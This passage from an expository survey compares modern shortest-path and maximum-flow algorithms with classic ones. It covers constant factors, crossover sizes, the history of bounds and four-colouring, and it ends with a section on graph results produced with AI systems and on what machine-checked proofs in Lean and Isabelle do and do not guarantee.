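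Rounding also affects the running time. The algorithm reduces the frontier by a factor k = log^(1/3) n, which rounds down to 2 for every graph with at least 256 and fewer than 134 million vertices. The number of recursion levels also jumps. On random graphs with 2^21, 2^23 and 2^24 vertices, the parameters give three levels, and the slowdown was 3.2 to 3.3. At 2^22 and 2^25 they give four levels, and the slowdown was 3.8. The asymptotic bound does not predict these jumps in slowdown, which are about as large as the whole gain it predicts between a thousand and a million vertices.

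Memory access is probably another large cause. Between 131,072 and 33.6 million vertices, Dijkstra's time per vertex on random graphs tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65 microseconds, although log n grew by less than half. The new algorithm's time per vertex quadrupled, from 0.62 to 2.46 microseconds, although log^(2/3) n grew by 29%. Processors read data much faster from their small cache than from main memory, and neither program's data fits in the cache at the larger size. The new algorithm scatters its data more widely and used nearly three times as much memory as Dijkstra's. A variant with hash tables used about 1.5 times as much. It was 5 to 30% slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on random graphs but up to 10% faster on the largest road networks. Castro and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to unfavourable memory access, but they timed whole runs, so the size of the cache's effect is still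 a guess. The Lightning Network study recommends counting cache misses directly.

Many inputs are easier for Dijkstra's algorithm than its worst case. When it searches a square grid with 16.8 million vertices, its frontier is a curve of several thousand vertices. Removing the nearest vertex takes about 12 or 13 comparisons, although log₂ n is 24. The 2025 algorithm was designed to avoid sorting a huge frontier, so it has less to gain on a grid like this.

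### How far away the crossover is

If Dijkstra's algorithm takes c₁·n log n time and the new algorithm takes c₂·n log^(2/3) n, the new algorithm is faster once log n exceeds (c₂/c₁)³. The crossover is at 256 vertices if c₂ is twice c₁, about 134 million if it is three times c₁, and 2^125, or about 4 × 10^37, if it is five times c₁.

Castro and colleagues estimated the constants by fitting curves to their timings. The average crossovers ranged from 10^212 vertices for random graphs to 10^2014 for rectangular grids. Their headline figure of 10^67 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for rectangular grids with random weights, which is the lowest of any of their intervals.

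These exponents are not very reliable. For square grids with straight-line distances, the fitted constants give a slowdown of 6 at 16.8 million vertices, but the measured slowdown was 3.4. The fit gives more weight to timings that vary less between runs, and so to small graphs. On small grids the new algorithm was up to 27 times slower. A simpler estimate is that if the new algorithm is r times slower at n vertices and both formulas hold from there on, the crossover is at n^(r³). With r = 3.4 at 2^24 vertices, that is about 2^970, or 10^292, compared with 10^1607 from the fit.

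Both figures are far larger than any real graph, but the cube makes the estimate extremely sensitive to the quality of the code. If the new program were twice as fast, the crossover would drop from 2^970 to about 2^121. If it were 3.4 times as fast, it would tie on the grid that Castro and colleagues tested.

### Maximum flow

The maximum-flow programs that people use have poor worst-case bounds. According to *Warm-starting Push-Relabel* (2024), a well-known 1997 study found that push–relabel was the fastest method on most types of network when it always pushed flow from the highest vertex. This version has a worst-case bound of O(n²√m). In later experiments, Dorit Hochbaum's pseudoflow algorithm was even faster.

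Nobody appears to have compared the speed of the almost-linear algorithm of Chen and colleagues with that of these codes, since no complete implementation of it has been published. Kavi (2024), in *Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, wrote several of its components in Python, including the low-stretch trees and the rebuilding schedule. Some of the components were written with ChatGPT. The thesis leaves out the construction of expanders, which the spanner needs. It also replaces the step-by-step descent along cycles with a general-purpose optimizer applied to the potential function, so its timings don't measure the speed of the full method.

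*Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* includes a full C++ program for its O(n² log^19 n log U) algorithm. This is apparently the first complete code for any general maximum-flow algorithm with a proven bound below m√n on some range of graphs. The program is meant to show that the method can be implemented in a reasonable length of code, and the paper calls it "not at all practical" because of the 19 logarithms. At a million vertices, log^19 n is about 5 × 10^24. On a dense graph with all constants set to one, n² log^19 n falls below n^2.5 only above about 2^315 vertices. The paper uses slower routines where they were easier to explain and program, with no attempt to keep the exponent of 19 small.

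Even without its logarithmic factors, this algorithm would be slow on some easy inputs. Its weighted push–relabel method raises a vertex as soon as the vertex has no edge left to push along, even if no flow is waiting there. Most practical versions push first and raise only when they have to. *Maximum Flow by Augmenting Paths in n^(2+o(1)) Time* notes that the new rule takes order n² steps even on a single directed path, where most other versions take order n. On a path with a million vertices, that is roughly a trillion steps instead of a million. The proof uses the rule to keep the flow paths short.

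### The bounds with every constant set to one

The table compares algorithms for shortest paths with non-negative weights on a graph with a billion vertices and a billion edges, where log n is about 30. It sets all the constants in their running times to one, which removes the effect of programming and shows how much time each algorithm could save at a realistic size. The last column also gives the largest constant factor, relative to Dijkstra's, at which each algorithm would break even.

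| Algorithm | Steps per vertex | Gain over Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, with the 1984 heap | 30.9 | 1 |
| Directed, April 2025 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Directed, Duan and colleagues, February 2026 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| Directed, Grishin and Zabokritskiy, November 2026 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| Undirected, Roditty and Kadria, September 2026 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Undirected, Gholami and Hajiaghayi, November 2026 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

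The February 2026 bound gives a higher value than the April 2025 bound until n is near 2^980. The slowdowns that Castro and colleagues measured on their largest graphs imply a constant factor 9 to 12 times that of Dijkstra's algorithm. At this input size, the 2025 bound is an improvement on Dijkstra's only if that ratio is below 3.2.

For negative weights, the formulas differ much more. At a billion vertices, the log⁸ n in the 2022 bound of Bernstein and colleagues is about 640 billion, while the √n in Goldberg's 1995 bound is about 32,000. With weights no lower than −1, the two bounds are equal at about 2^108 vertices, or 3 × 10^32. With four edges per vertex, the 2023 bound of Bringmann and colleagues drops below Goldberg's at about six billion vertices, and the 2025 bound does so at about 40 million. In three years, theoretical work alone lowered the crossover from an impossible size to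 that of a large road network.

The flow algorithm of Chen and colleagues fares worst. Kavi traced its m^(o(1)) factor through the proof and obtained e^(O(log^(7/8) m · log log m)), with natural logarithms. If the hidden constant is 1, the factor is about 5 × 10^18 for a billion edges. At that size, Liu and Sidford's 2019 bound has a factor of only about 2,400 when all capacities are 1, and the newer bound would become smaller only when m has more than 10^15 digits. Kavi also compares the newer bound with Edmonds–Karp, an augmenting-path method from 1972 whose running time is at most m³ on a connected graph. At ten billion edges the newer bound is 16 times m³, and it stays below m³ only once m has about 13 million digits.

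This calculation is fragile because the constant is in the exponent. With 0.1 in place of 1, the factor for a billion edges would be about 74. Nobody has worked out the constant's true value, and the proof was not written to make it small. Edmonds–Karp also rarely needs close to the m³ steps its worst-case formula allows.

### What a slow implementation says about later versions

The measurements are good evidence about particular programs on sparse graphs with up to about 34 million vertices. They also show which steps slow an algorithm down. For instance, splitting every vertex into copies made the 2025 algorithm up to 16 times slower on random graphs, so a practical version will need to avoid that step or split only vertices with many edges.

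These measurements are much weaker evidence about an algorithm that replaces the expensive parts. The February 2026 algorithm replaces the rounds of Bellman–Ford with short Dijkstra searches, which may use the cache better because each search stays in a small part of the graph. But its bookkeeping for groups of frontier vertices is new, and nobody seems to have timed it. Neither the measured factor of 3 or 4 nor the larger value of its formula shows whether it would be faster in practice.

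The Lightning Network study notes that Dijkstra's algorithm originally took order n² time, and it credits Donald Johnson's 1977 priority queue with the first practical speedup. That precedent is encouraging, but there is less room for improvement now. Dijkstra's algorithm has since had decades of tuning, and on a billion vertices the directed bounds in the table would make the new algorithms at most four times faster, even if all their constant factors matched Dijkstra's.

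Some of the newest algorithms cannot be meaningfully tested on real inputs. Grishin and Zabokritskiy's algorithm falls back on Dijkstra's algorithm with a Fibonacci heap, a method from 1984, unless log₂(N + 2) exceeds 2^8211, where N is the number of vertices after splitting. For N to be that large, its number of binary digits would itself have to be a number with at least 2,472 digits, so any experiment would time only the 1984 method.

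## The historical record: when each bound fell and what it needed

The O(mn) bound of Bellman–Ford for real weights stood for about 65 years, and the 1984 bound for Dijkstra's algorithm for about 40. The table dates the main records. For flows and negative weights, it omits logarithms, o(1) terms and factors of log U and log W, so each new row improves the bound by a power of n or m. For non-negative weights, only logarithmic factors have been left to improve since 1977, so the table keeps them. The last column marks waits of 15 years or more. Most of the older dates come from the histories by Chen and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues, and Duong. The table omits Elmasry's 2024 bound, which was refuted.

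| Problem | Year | Bound | Found by | Wait for the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, integer capacities | 1951 | mn²U | Dantzig | |
| | mid-1950s | m × value of the flow | Ford and Fulkerson | |
| | 1970 | mn² | Dinitz | |
| | 1980 | mn | Galil and Naamad | 18 years |
| | 1998 | m · min(√m, n^(2/3)) | Goldberg and Rao | 16 years |
| | 2014 | m√n | Lee and Sidford | |
| | 2021 | m + n^1.5 | van den Brand, Lee and others | |
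| | 2022 | m | Chen and colleagues | |
| Negative integer weights | 1950s | mn | Shimbel, Ford, Bellman, Moore | about 30 years |
| | 1985 | mn^(3/4) | Gabow | |
| | 1989 | m√n | Gabow and Tarjan | 27 years |
| | 2016 | m^(10/7) | Cohen and colleagues | |
| | 2020 | m^(4/3), or m + n^1.5 | Axiotis and colleagues; van den Brand and others | |
| | 2022 | m | Bernstein and colleagues | |
| Negative real weights | 1950s | mn | as above | about 65 years |
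| | 2023 | mn^(8/9) | Fineman | |
| | 2024 | mn^(4/5) | Huang, Jin and Quanrud | |
| | 2025 | about mn^0.7, or n^2.5 | Quanrud and Tajkhorshid; Li, Li, Rao and Zhang | |
| | February 2026 | n² | Khanna and Song; Li and colleagues | |
| | July 2026 | m (preprint) | Hair and colleagues | |
| Non-negative real weights | 1956 | n² | Dijkstra | 21 years |
| | 1977 | m log n | Johnson | |
| | 1984 | m + n log n | Fredman and Tarjan | 39 years (undirected), 41 (directed) |
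| | 2023 | m√(log n · log log n), undirected | Duan and colleagues | |
| | 2025 | m log^(2/3) n, directed | Duan and colleagues | |
| | February 2026 | m√(log n · log log n), directed, sparse | Duan and colleagues | |
| | September 2026 | m√(log n) · (log log n · log log log n)^(1/4), undirected | Roditty and Kadria | |
| | November 2026 | n√(log n) · (log log n)^(1/4), directed, m = O(n) (preprint) | Grishin and Zabokritskiy | |
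| | November 2026 | m + n log log log n, undirected (preprint) | Gholami and Hajiaghayi | |

On sparse graphs, the bound for shortest paths with non-negative weights went unimproved for even longer than the table suggests. If m is proportional to n, Johnson's bound is already n log n, and the 1984 heap did not lower it.

The flow bound fell gradually until 2022. Researchers had proved the 1998 formula in the 1970s for networks whose capacities are all 1, and Goldberg and Rao extended it to larger capacities. On graphs with a fixed number of edges per vertex, m√n, m + n^1.5 and their bound all grow like n^1.5. The exponent on such graphs first dropped below 3/2 in 2021, to 3/2 − 1/328 and soon afterwards to 3/2 − 1/58. At a million edges, those exponents give values 4% and 21% below m^1.5. In 2022 the exponent fell to 1, a much larger drop than the earlier gains suggested.

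By contrast, the mn bound for shortest paths with real weights stood from the 1950s until 2023, and then at least seven papers lowered it in about three years. Most kept Fineman's first step of lowering betweenness and improved the later steps. The directed bound for non-negative weights also fell three times within 19 months of the first improvement. Before 2023, the mn bound had looked at least as final as n log n, so how long a bound had stood was a poor guide to how much it could still be improved.

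### The chain of tools behind the flow algorithm

The 2022 flow algorithm uses tools that other researchers developed over the previous four decades. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan published link-cut trees in 1983, partly to speed up flow algorithms. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method for linear programming inspired the potential function that Chen and colleagues use. Low-stretch spanning trees, which supply the short list of candidate cycles, date from 1995.

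In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a near-linear-time algorithm for Laplacian systems, the linear equations that determine how current spreads through a network of resistors. Four years later, Samuel Daitch and Spielman combined it with an interior-point method to solve minimum-cost flow in about m^1.5 time, the first progress on that problem in two decades. Later work either reduced the number of Laplacian systems to solve or used data structures to update their solutions instead of recomputing them. This line of work produced most of the flow bounds between 2008 and 2021.

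Chen and colleagues no longer solve electrical problems. They kept Spielman and Teng's technique of shrinking the graph recursively, according to van den Brand and colleagues. Their way of contracting forests comes from Aleksander Mądry's 2010 work. The newest piece is a 2021 data structure by Julia Chuzhoy and Thatchaphol Saranurak, which finds short paths in a graph that is losing edges. The flow algorithm uses it to route removed edges through the spanner.

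The central idea of Chen and colleagues' algorithm was 30 years old, but it was of little use for speed without later tools. In 1992, Wallacher and Zimmermann published an interior-point method that solved minimum-cost flow through a series of minimum-ratio cycles. Chen and colleagues learned of the connection from a reader. The 1992 method finds each cycle exactly, and nothing guarantees that one cycle problem resembles the next, so an algorithm cannot reuse earlier work. Chen and colleagues proved that their own cycle problems change slowly and that approximate solutions are enough, and by then there were data structures that could exploit both facts.

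### An elementary algorithm in the same year

Bernstein and colleagues call their algorithm for negative weights simple, and they know of no technique it shares with the flow algorithm. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford, Johnson's price functions from 1977 and Goldberg's scaling step from 1995. Their reduction for negative cycles is essentially one Eugene Lawler published in 1966. Researchers have studied the remaining ingredient, low-diameter decomposition, since the 1980s.

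The closest earlier version of that last ingredient, a decomposition for directed graphs, appeared in a 2020 paper by Bernstein, Maximilian Probst Gutenberg and Wulff-Nilsen. It handled graphs that change over time and was too slow for this purpose, so Bernstein and colleagues simplified it and made it faster. Their main contribution was finding this new use for such a decomposition, as they knew of no earlier use for a problem with negative weights, or in an ordinary algorithm that runs on one processor and a fixed graph.

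"Simple" here describes the tools and the proof. The first version was far from practical, and making it competitive took further ideas. One of these was old too, a 1995 method of Paul Seymour that Li, Mowry and Rao built on in their 2025 algorithm.

In 2022 the fastest algorithms for bipartite matching, disjoint paths, vertex connectivity and many other textbook problems were reductions to complicated flow algorithms, and Bernstein and colleagues also suggested looking for simple replacements. Combinatorial algorithms for matching and maximum flow followed in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 Haeupler and colleagues gave one for minimum-cost flow, where the last combinatorial improvement was Goldberg and Tarjan's of 1987. Their algorithm is hardly simple, since it depends on hierarchies of expanders and the paper runs to more than 90 pages. It also helps only on dense graphs. With four edges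 per vertex, n² is a quarter of mn, and the n^(o(1)) factor may well be larger than four.

The table compares how long each result came after the newest tool that it borrowed.

| Result | Borrowed tools | Newest tool | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, 2022 | link-cut trees (1983), interior-point methods (1984), low-stretch trees (1995), recursion from Laplacian solvers (2004), forest contraction (2010), paths in shrinking graphs (2021) | 2021 | 1 |
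| Negative integer weights, 2022 | Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford (1950s), price functions (1977), low-diameter decomposition (1980s), scaling (1985–1995), its directed version (2020) | 2020 | 2 |
| Directed, non-negative weights, 2025 | Bellman–Ford (1950s), linear-time medians (1973), partial sorting for bottleneck paths (2018) | 2018 | 7 |
| Undirected, non-negative weights, November 2026 | linear-time medians (1973), component hierarchies (1999 and 2005), random tree embeddings (2004) | 2005 | 21 |

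The second gap would be 27 years if we left out the directed decomposition, which Bernstein and colleagues largely rebuilt anyway. The last row depends on a preprint that nobody has independently confirmed. Hindsight also makes it easier to see which tools mattered. A gap of 21 years means that the parts existed, but we can't tell from it how hard it was to see that they fitted together.

### What specialists had expected

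Most shortest-path researchers thought the sorting barrier was real. According to Tsinghua University's *Congratulations! Duan Ran's research team has won the Best Paper Award* (2025), researchers had been trying to get around such barriers since the 1970s, sometimes successfully. For minimum spanning trees, which connect all the vertices at the lowest total weight, Andrew Yao found an O(m log log n) algorithm in 1975, and David Karger, Philip Klein and Tarjan reached randomized linear time in the 1990s. Shortest paths seemed much harder because an algorithm has to add weights as well as compare them.

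Thorup and others broke the barrier around 2000 for restricted kinds of weights. "The research stopped for a very long time," Duan told Quanta Magazine ("New Method Is the Fastest Way To Find the Best Routes"). He had been interested in the problem for almost 20 years, since graduate school, and found a promising approach in 2021. By late 2022 he had recruited three students, and the undirected algorithm came a few months later. The directed algorithm took until late 2024 and needed both the technique from his 2018 paper on bottleneck paths and a new way to avoid randomness, which Xiao Mao thought of in March 2024 after hearing Duan give a talk.

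The team's choice of tools also surprised specialists. Thorup said he would almost call Bellman–Ford "anti-promising" because it is so much slower than Dijkstra's algorithm. He added that the result could have come 50 years earlier. Most of its ingredients are old enough to support this claim, though the 2018 technique complicates it. Tarjan called the team audacious for thinking they could break the barrier. He expected further improvements, which came within a year.

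Experts also misjudged work already under way. Bernstein's estimate of how many logarithmic factors his own framework needed soon proved too high.

These opinions are weak evidence about how well experts forecast. Journalists and universities collected most of them after the barrier had fallen, when surprise makes a better story, and nobody seems to have recorded odds beforehand. News stories also leave out problems on which experts expected progress that never came.

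### Four-colouring a planar graph

Bounds for other classic problems have improved in the same period. The four-colour theorem states that the vertices of any planar graph can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbours match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, and in 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Seymour and Robin Thomas gave an algorithm that finds such a colouring in order n² time. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to O(n log n). On 30 October the same group reduced it to O(n) in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026). Order n is the best possible, because an algorithm has to write down n colours.

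All of these algorithms remove a small pattern of vertices, colour the rest of the graph and then put the pattern back, which may require recolouring. Suppose the pattern is one vertex whose neighbours a, b, c and d, in circular order, have colours 1, 2, 3 and 4. If c is outside the connected region of vertices coloured 1 or 3 that contains a, swapping the two colours throughout that region changes a to colour 3 and frees colour 1. If c is inside, the region separates b from d. Swapping colours 2 and 4 in the connected region of those colours that contains b then changes b to colour 4, leaves d unchanged and frees colour 2. Alfred Kempe introduced such swaps in 1879. Each swap can affect a constant fraction of the graph, so it takes linear time.

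Earlier proofs guaranteed only one removable pattern at a time, so an algorithm based on them shrinks the graph by a few vertices per round and needs order n rounds. Inoue and colleagues proved that a graph with the maximum number of edges always contains either a number of separate patterns proportional to n or equally many short cycles that serve the same purpose. Their algorithm removes all of them at once, colours the smaller graph recursively, and repairs all the patterns together in O(log n) rounds of swaps. The linear-time version adds a data structure that takes O(n) time to prepare and then handles each round in O(n/log n) time on average.

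This improvement first needed new mathematics, and needed a new data structure only to remove the last logarithmic factor. It also needed a lot of computing. The list of patterns has 8,202 entries, compared with 633 in the 1997 proof, and the programs have to cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods. They group these neighbourhoods, so a machine with 256 cores can finish the checks in a couple of hours.

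The constants in the proof are enormous. A random round of swaps brings a given pattern closer to repair with a proven probability of only 1 in 786,432, and a pattern may need 25 such successes in a row. The resulting guarantee for the randomized version is about 10^149 · ln n rounds. Runs should need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

The improved maximum flow bound also led to better bounds for other problems, including building Gomory–Hu trees. The 1961 method for building such a tree computes n − 1 maximum flows. *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2026) cites a 2023 almost-linear algorithm by Amir Abboud, Jason Li, Debmalya Panigrahi and Saranurak, and a deterministic one from 2025.

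### Bounds that did not move

The time bound for strongly polynomial maximum flow has hardly changed in more than 40 years. A strongly polynomial algorithm uses a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on n and m, not on the capacities. The almost-linear algorithm is not strongly polynomial because its running time includes a factor of log U. By the early 1980s, strongly polynomial algorithms took Õ(mn) time. Orlin's 2013 algorithm, together with an earlier one for denser graphs, removed the remaining logarithms, but *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026) notes that nobody has improved the bound by a power of n or m. That paper contributes a parallel algorithm, which still does Õ(mn) work in total.

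*From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) identifies a key bottleneck in Orlin's algorithm. The algorithm solves a series of approximate flow problems, and to set them up it has to track which vertices can reach which others as a graph gains edges. The best known data structure for that task, Giuseppe Italiano's from 1986, takes O(mn) time over all the insertions.

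Until 2023, shortest paths with negative real weights were in the same position. Their mn bound has since fallen almost to m, if the July 2026 proof is right, but the bound for flow has not changed.

The gap matters little for integer capacities that fit in a machine word, because log U is at most 64, but it does matter for arbitrary real capacities.

### Counts across many problems

The problems in this section are a biased sample, since most were chosen because their bounds fell. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson looked at the field as a whole in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They assembled 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, where each family is the set of algorithms that solve one problem. They compared worst-case running times at fixed input sizes, assuming that constant factors had stayed the same.

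About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For moderately large inputs, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

The half that barely improved includes problems with no room left for improvement. Merge sort, for example, matched the lower bound for comparison sorting in 1945. Other families in that half may still have room to improve if no one has proved a matching lower bound.

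Sherry and Thompson's method also leaves out constants, so it would count the 2022 flow algorithm as a large gain on sparse graphs, although nobody has timed a complete version. They finished their study before that algorithm and the new shortest-path results appeared.

Katja Grace measured actual performance in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers satisfiability solvers, chess and Go programs, integer factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, though the data were noisy. Most gains were small, and over the years they formed a fairly smooth curve.

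Worst-case bounds improve in jumps separated by long periods without change, and software can improve during those periods. For example, Hochbaum's pseudoflow algorithm overtook the push–relabel codes while the general bound for maximum flow stayed the same.

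## Results produced with AI systems

Claude's all-pairs shortest-path algorithm of October 2026 is the clearest case of an AI system finding a new graph algorithm. The main result is unlikely to be wrong, because Chan and colleagues also beat the conjectured n³ bound, with a different algorithm.

For single-source shortest paths, the role of AI is smaller or harder to establish. Gholami and Hajiaghayi acknowledge that AI models helped with their November preprint on undirected graphs. Grishin and Zabokritskiy's algorithm for directed graphs, from the same month, builds on two public drafts with no named author.

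### The undirected preprint

Gholami and Hajiaghayi report in a note before their references that two OpenAI models, GPT Astra 6.2 and GPT Astra 6, helped develop some of the proofs and draft the text. Gemini Neon and GPT Sol helped with the writing. The two authors take responsibility for the results.

The note doesn't specify which proofs the models worked on, so they may have supplied a central idea, such as the certificates for detours, or only filled in routine estimates. Some disclosures are much more detailed. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a theory paper from the same month on an unrelated problem, has a single author, who chose the questions and designed the workflow. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the formal proofs, and reviewed one another's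 work. The author read and edited the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main formal definitions and statements.

Gholami and Hajiaghayi also released files for Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their 3-SAT results. The note links to the files but doesn't specify which lemmas they cover. As of November 2026, nobody outside the project appears to have published a review of the files or the written proof. Timing experiments can't test the main construction because it applies only to graphs with at least about 2^589 vertices, so the claim depends on its proof.

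### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. This catches mistakes that human readers can overlook in a 40-page argument. But the kernel checks only the theorem as stated in the file, so a person still has to compare that theorem with the claim in the paper.

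A Lean file can also contain much less than its title suggests. Users can skip a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes an AI-generated file for a problem from the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad. The file contains four verified helper lemmas but no proof of the main theorem.

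Two graph papers from November 2026 state their coverage precisely:

- *Exact Shortest Paths and Maximum Flow in Planar Networks* (2026) studies networks in which each computer exchanges short messages with its neighbours. Its Lean files have no skipped proofs and use only three standard axioms. They cover some supporting lemmas, but not the distributed algorithm, its number of message rounds or any part of the proof of the minimum-cut theorem.
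- *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) shows how to arrange a sparse graph as a line of small overlapping groups of vertices. One main theorem, whose written proof takes 12 pages, has a complete formal proof. Another part of the work assumes an inequality that a different researcher proved in a separate Lean project. The paper's team compiled that project and checked that the inequality matched, but their own software package doesn't rebuild it.

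Even a complete proof depends on its definitions, so two correct theorems about distances could describe very different problems. The planar paper defines a distance as the greatest lower bound on the lengths of all walks, which may repeat vertices. Another formalization, *Theory BMSSP_Correctness*, uses the length of the shortest walk that repeats no vertex. The definitions agree only when no cycle is negative. In the four-vertex graph with the negative loop between a and b, the lengths of walks to t have no lower bound, while the shortest walk that repeats no vertex has length 4.

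### Proving a running time

A running time is harder to formalize than a distance because a mathematical function specifies an output but not the number of steps needed to compute it. A theorem that a program returns the distances 0, 2, 3 and 5 for the original four-vertex graph would still be true if the program tried every possible path. Proving a time bound requires defining a machine, specifying how much time each operation takes and counting the operations.

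The formal definition must also count running time as the paper's model does. If it let a program read the digits of the weights without counting those steps, a time bound could be true in Lean but not support a claim in the comparison-addition model.

*BMSSP Correctness*, a formalization of the 2025 directed algorithm in a similar proof checker called Isabelle, shows how far such a proof can go. Its developers used AI assistance for the proof engineering. They prove three separate claims:

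1. A program that can actually run returns the exact distances on finite directed graphs whose weights are natural numbers.
2. A separate description of the recursion meets the O(m log^(2/3) n) bound, given a price for each queue operation.
3. The partially sorted queue can carry out its operations at those prices.

No theorem connects the program to a number of machine steps. The time bound also assumes that shortest paths have no ties. The published algorithm ensures this with its tie-breaking rules, as *Theory BMSSP_Top_Level_Bounds* explains. If the assumptions contradicted one another, the theorem would be true but apply to no graph. The developers ruled this out by showing that directed paths of every size meet the assumptions.

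The flaw that Castro and colleagues found in the 2025 paper shows why the second and third claims matter. It affected only the time bound, so a formal proof that the distances are correct would not have exposed it.

The same applies to Gholami and Hajiaghayi's preprint. Dijkstra's algorithm already finds exact distances, so only the expected number of steps is new. To verify that number, their Lean files would have to define the permitted operations, count them and average the count over the random samples. A proof that the distances are exact would still be useful, because the construction with copied vertices is intricate, but it wouldn't confirm the improvement.

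### Two drafts without an author

Grishin and Zabokritskiy took their recursion from a draft called B1, dated 20 September 2026, and adapted the queue and some counting arguments from another called C-HD, whose status is dated 21 September. Both drafts are in a public software package under the account name spicylemonade. It is unclear from the references whether a person or an AI system wrote the drafts or the package, because no author is given for any of them.

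The drafts have been verified to different degrees, and the package labels B1 as unverified historical background. B1's main theorem gives sparse directed graphs the same bound that Roditty and Kadria proved for sparse undirected graphs that month. The draft also contains a more general formula for denser graphs, but the theorem omits it because that case has no final pseudocode.

The title of C-HD says that its result is "formalized" for graphs with up to (log n)^(3/4) edges per vertex, or about 12 when n is 2^27. Its bound is

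O(n + m + m log(m/n) + m^(1/3)(n log n)^(2/3))

With a constant number of edges per vertex, this is O(n log^(2/3) n), the same as the 2025 bound. With √(log n) edges per vertex, C-HD's bound is n(log n)^(5/6), while the February 2026 bound of Duan and colleagues is no better than Dijkstra's n log n. If C-HD is correct, it is faster than Dijkstra's algorithm on these graphs and on denser ones, up to almost log n edges per vertex. Grishin and Zabokritskiy call C-HD a candidate and compare their bound with it only at lower densities.

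Grishin and Zabokritskiy use only the package's Lean theorems that bound the time for inserting, deleting, merging and removing entries in the queue, and the number of blocks it can contain. They prove by hand that their recursion satisfies the conditions of these theorems. Lean has therefore checked one component of the algorithm, but the bound for the whole algorithm depends on a written proof.

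### Graph algorithms in the larger AI releases

OpenAI has published two large collections of AI-produced mathematics. One of them, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents results on ten long-standing problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists their fields as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. None of these results is a faster algorithm for flow or shortest paths.

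The second collection, released on 6 October 2026, is much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is a success rate of about nine groups for every 100 problems. There is no comparable rate for human research on graph algorithms, because few people publish failed attempts. An average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

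Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* mentions "improvements to key computer algorithms" but doesn't name them. The closest match in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. A proof would set limits on such algorithms but would not speed up any flow or shortest-path algorithm. With 722 manuscripts, the press could easily have missed a relevant result.

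Much of the release still needs checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the collection, but the share with errors is probably higher because specialists had had little time to read the rest. Engadget reported that OpenAI's advisory group had confirmed the results, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

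A correct proof can still raise questions about credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten earlier results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean cannot detect this because it checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms.

Scientific American reported that an AI-generated proof seemed to settle the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any graph where removing one edge never disconnects anything, some collection of cycles uses every edge exactly twice. If we ignore directions in the four-vertex example, the triangles s–a–b and a–b–t and the outer cycle s–a–t–b form such a collection. The result isn't an algorithm, and it doesn't speed up any of the algorithms for flow or shortest paths.

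AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs and an automatic test to keep those with the best scores. This works well when a computer can calculate the score, such as the number of multiplications needed to multiply two small matrices. It is poorly suited to improving asymptotic bounds. For example, in a search scored by running time on the graphs that Castro and colleagues used, the 2025 shortest-path algorithm would have lost to Dijkstra's every time. AlphaEvolve does not appear to have set any records for flow or single-source shortest paths.

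### The size of the gains

The table compares each improvement for sparse graphs with non-negative weights to the bound it replaced. The gain is the old bound divided by the new one, ignoring constants. Here λ is log log n and μ is log log log n.

| Result | Replaced bound | Gain as n grows | Gain at n = 2^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, 2023 | Dijkstra | √(log n / λ) | 2.5 |
| Undirected, September 2026 | 2023 | (λ/μ)^(1/4) | 1.2 |
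| Undirected, November 2026 | September 2026 | √(log n) · λ^(1/4) / μ^(3/4) | 2.9 |
| Directed, April 2025 | Dijkstra | log^(1/3) n | 3.1 |
| Directed, February 2026 | April 2025 | log^(1/6) n / √λ | 0.8 |
| Directed, B1 draft, September 2026 | February 2026 | (λ/μ)^(1/4) | 1.2 |
| Directed, November 2026 | B1 draft | μ^(1/4) | 1.2 |

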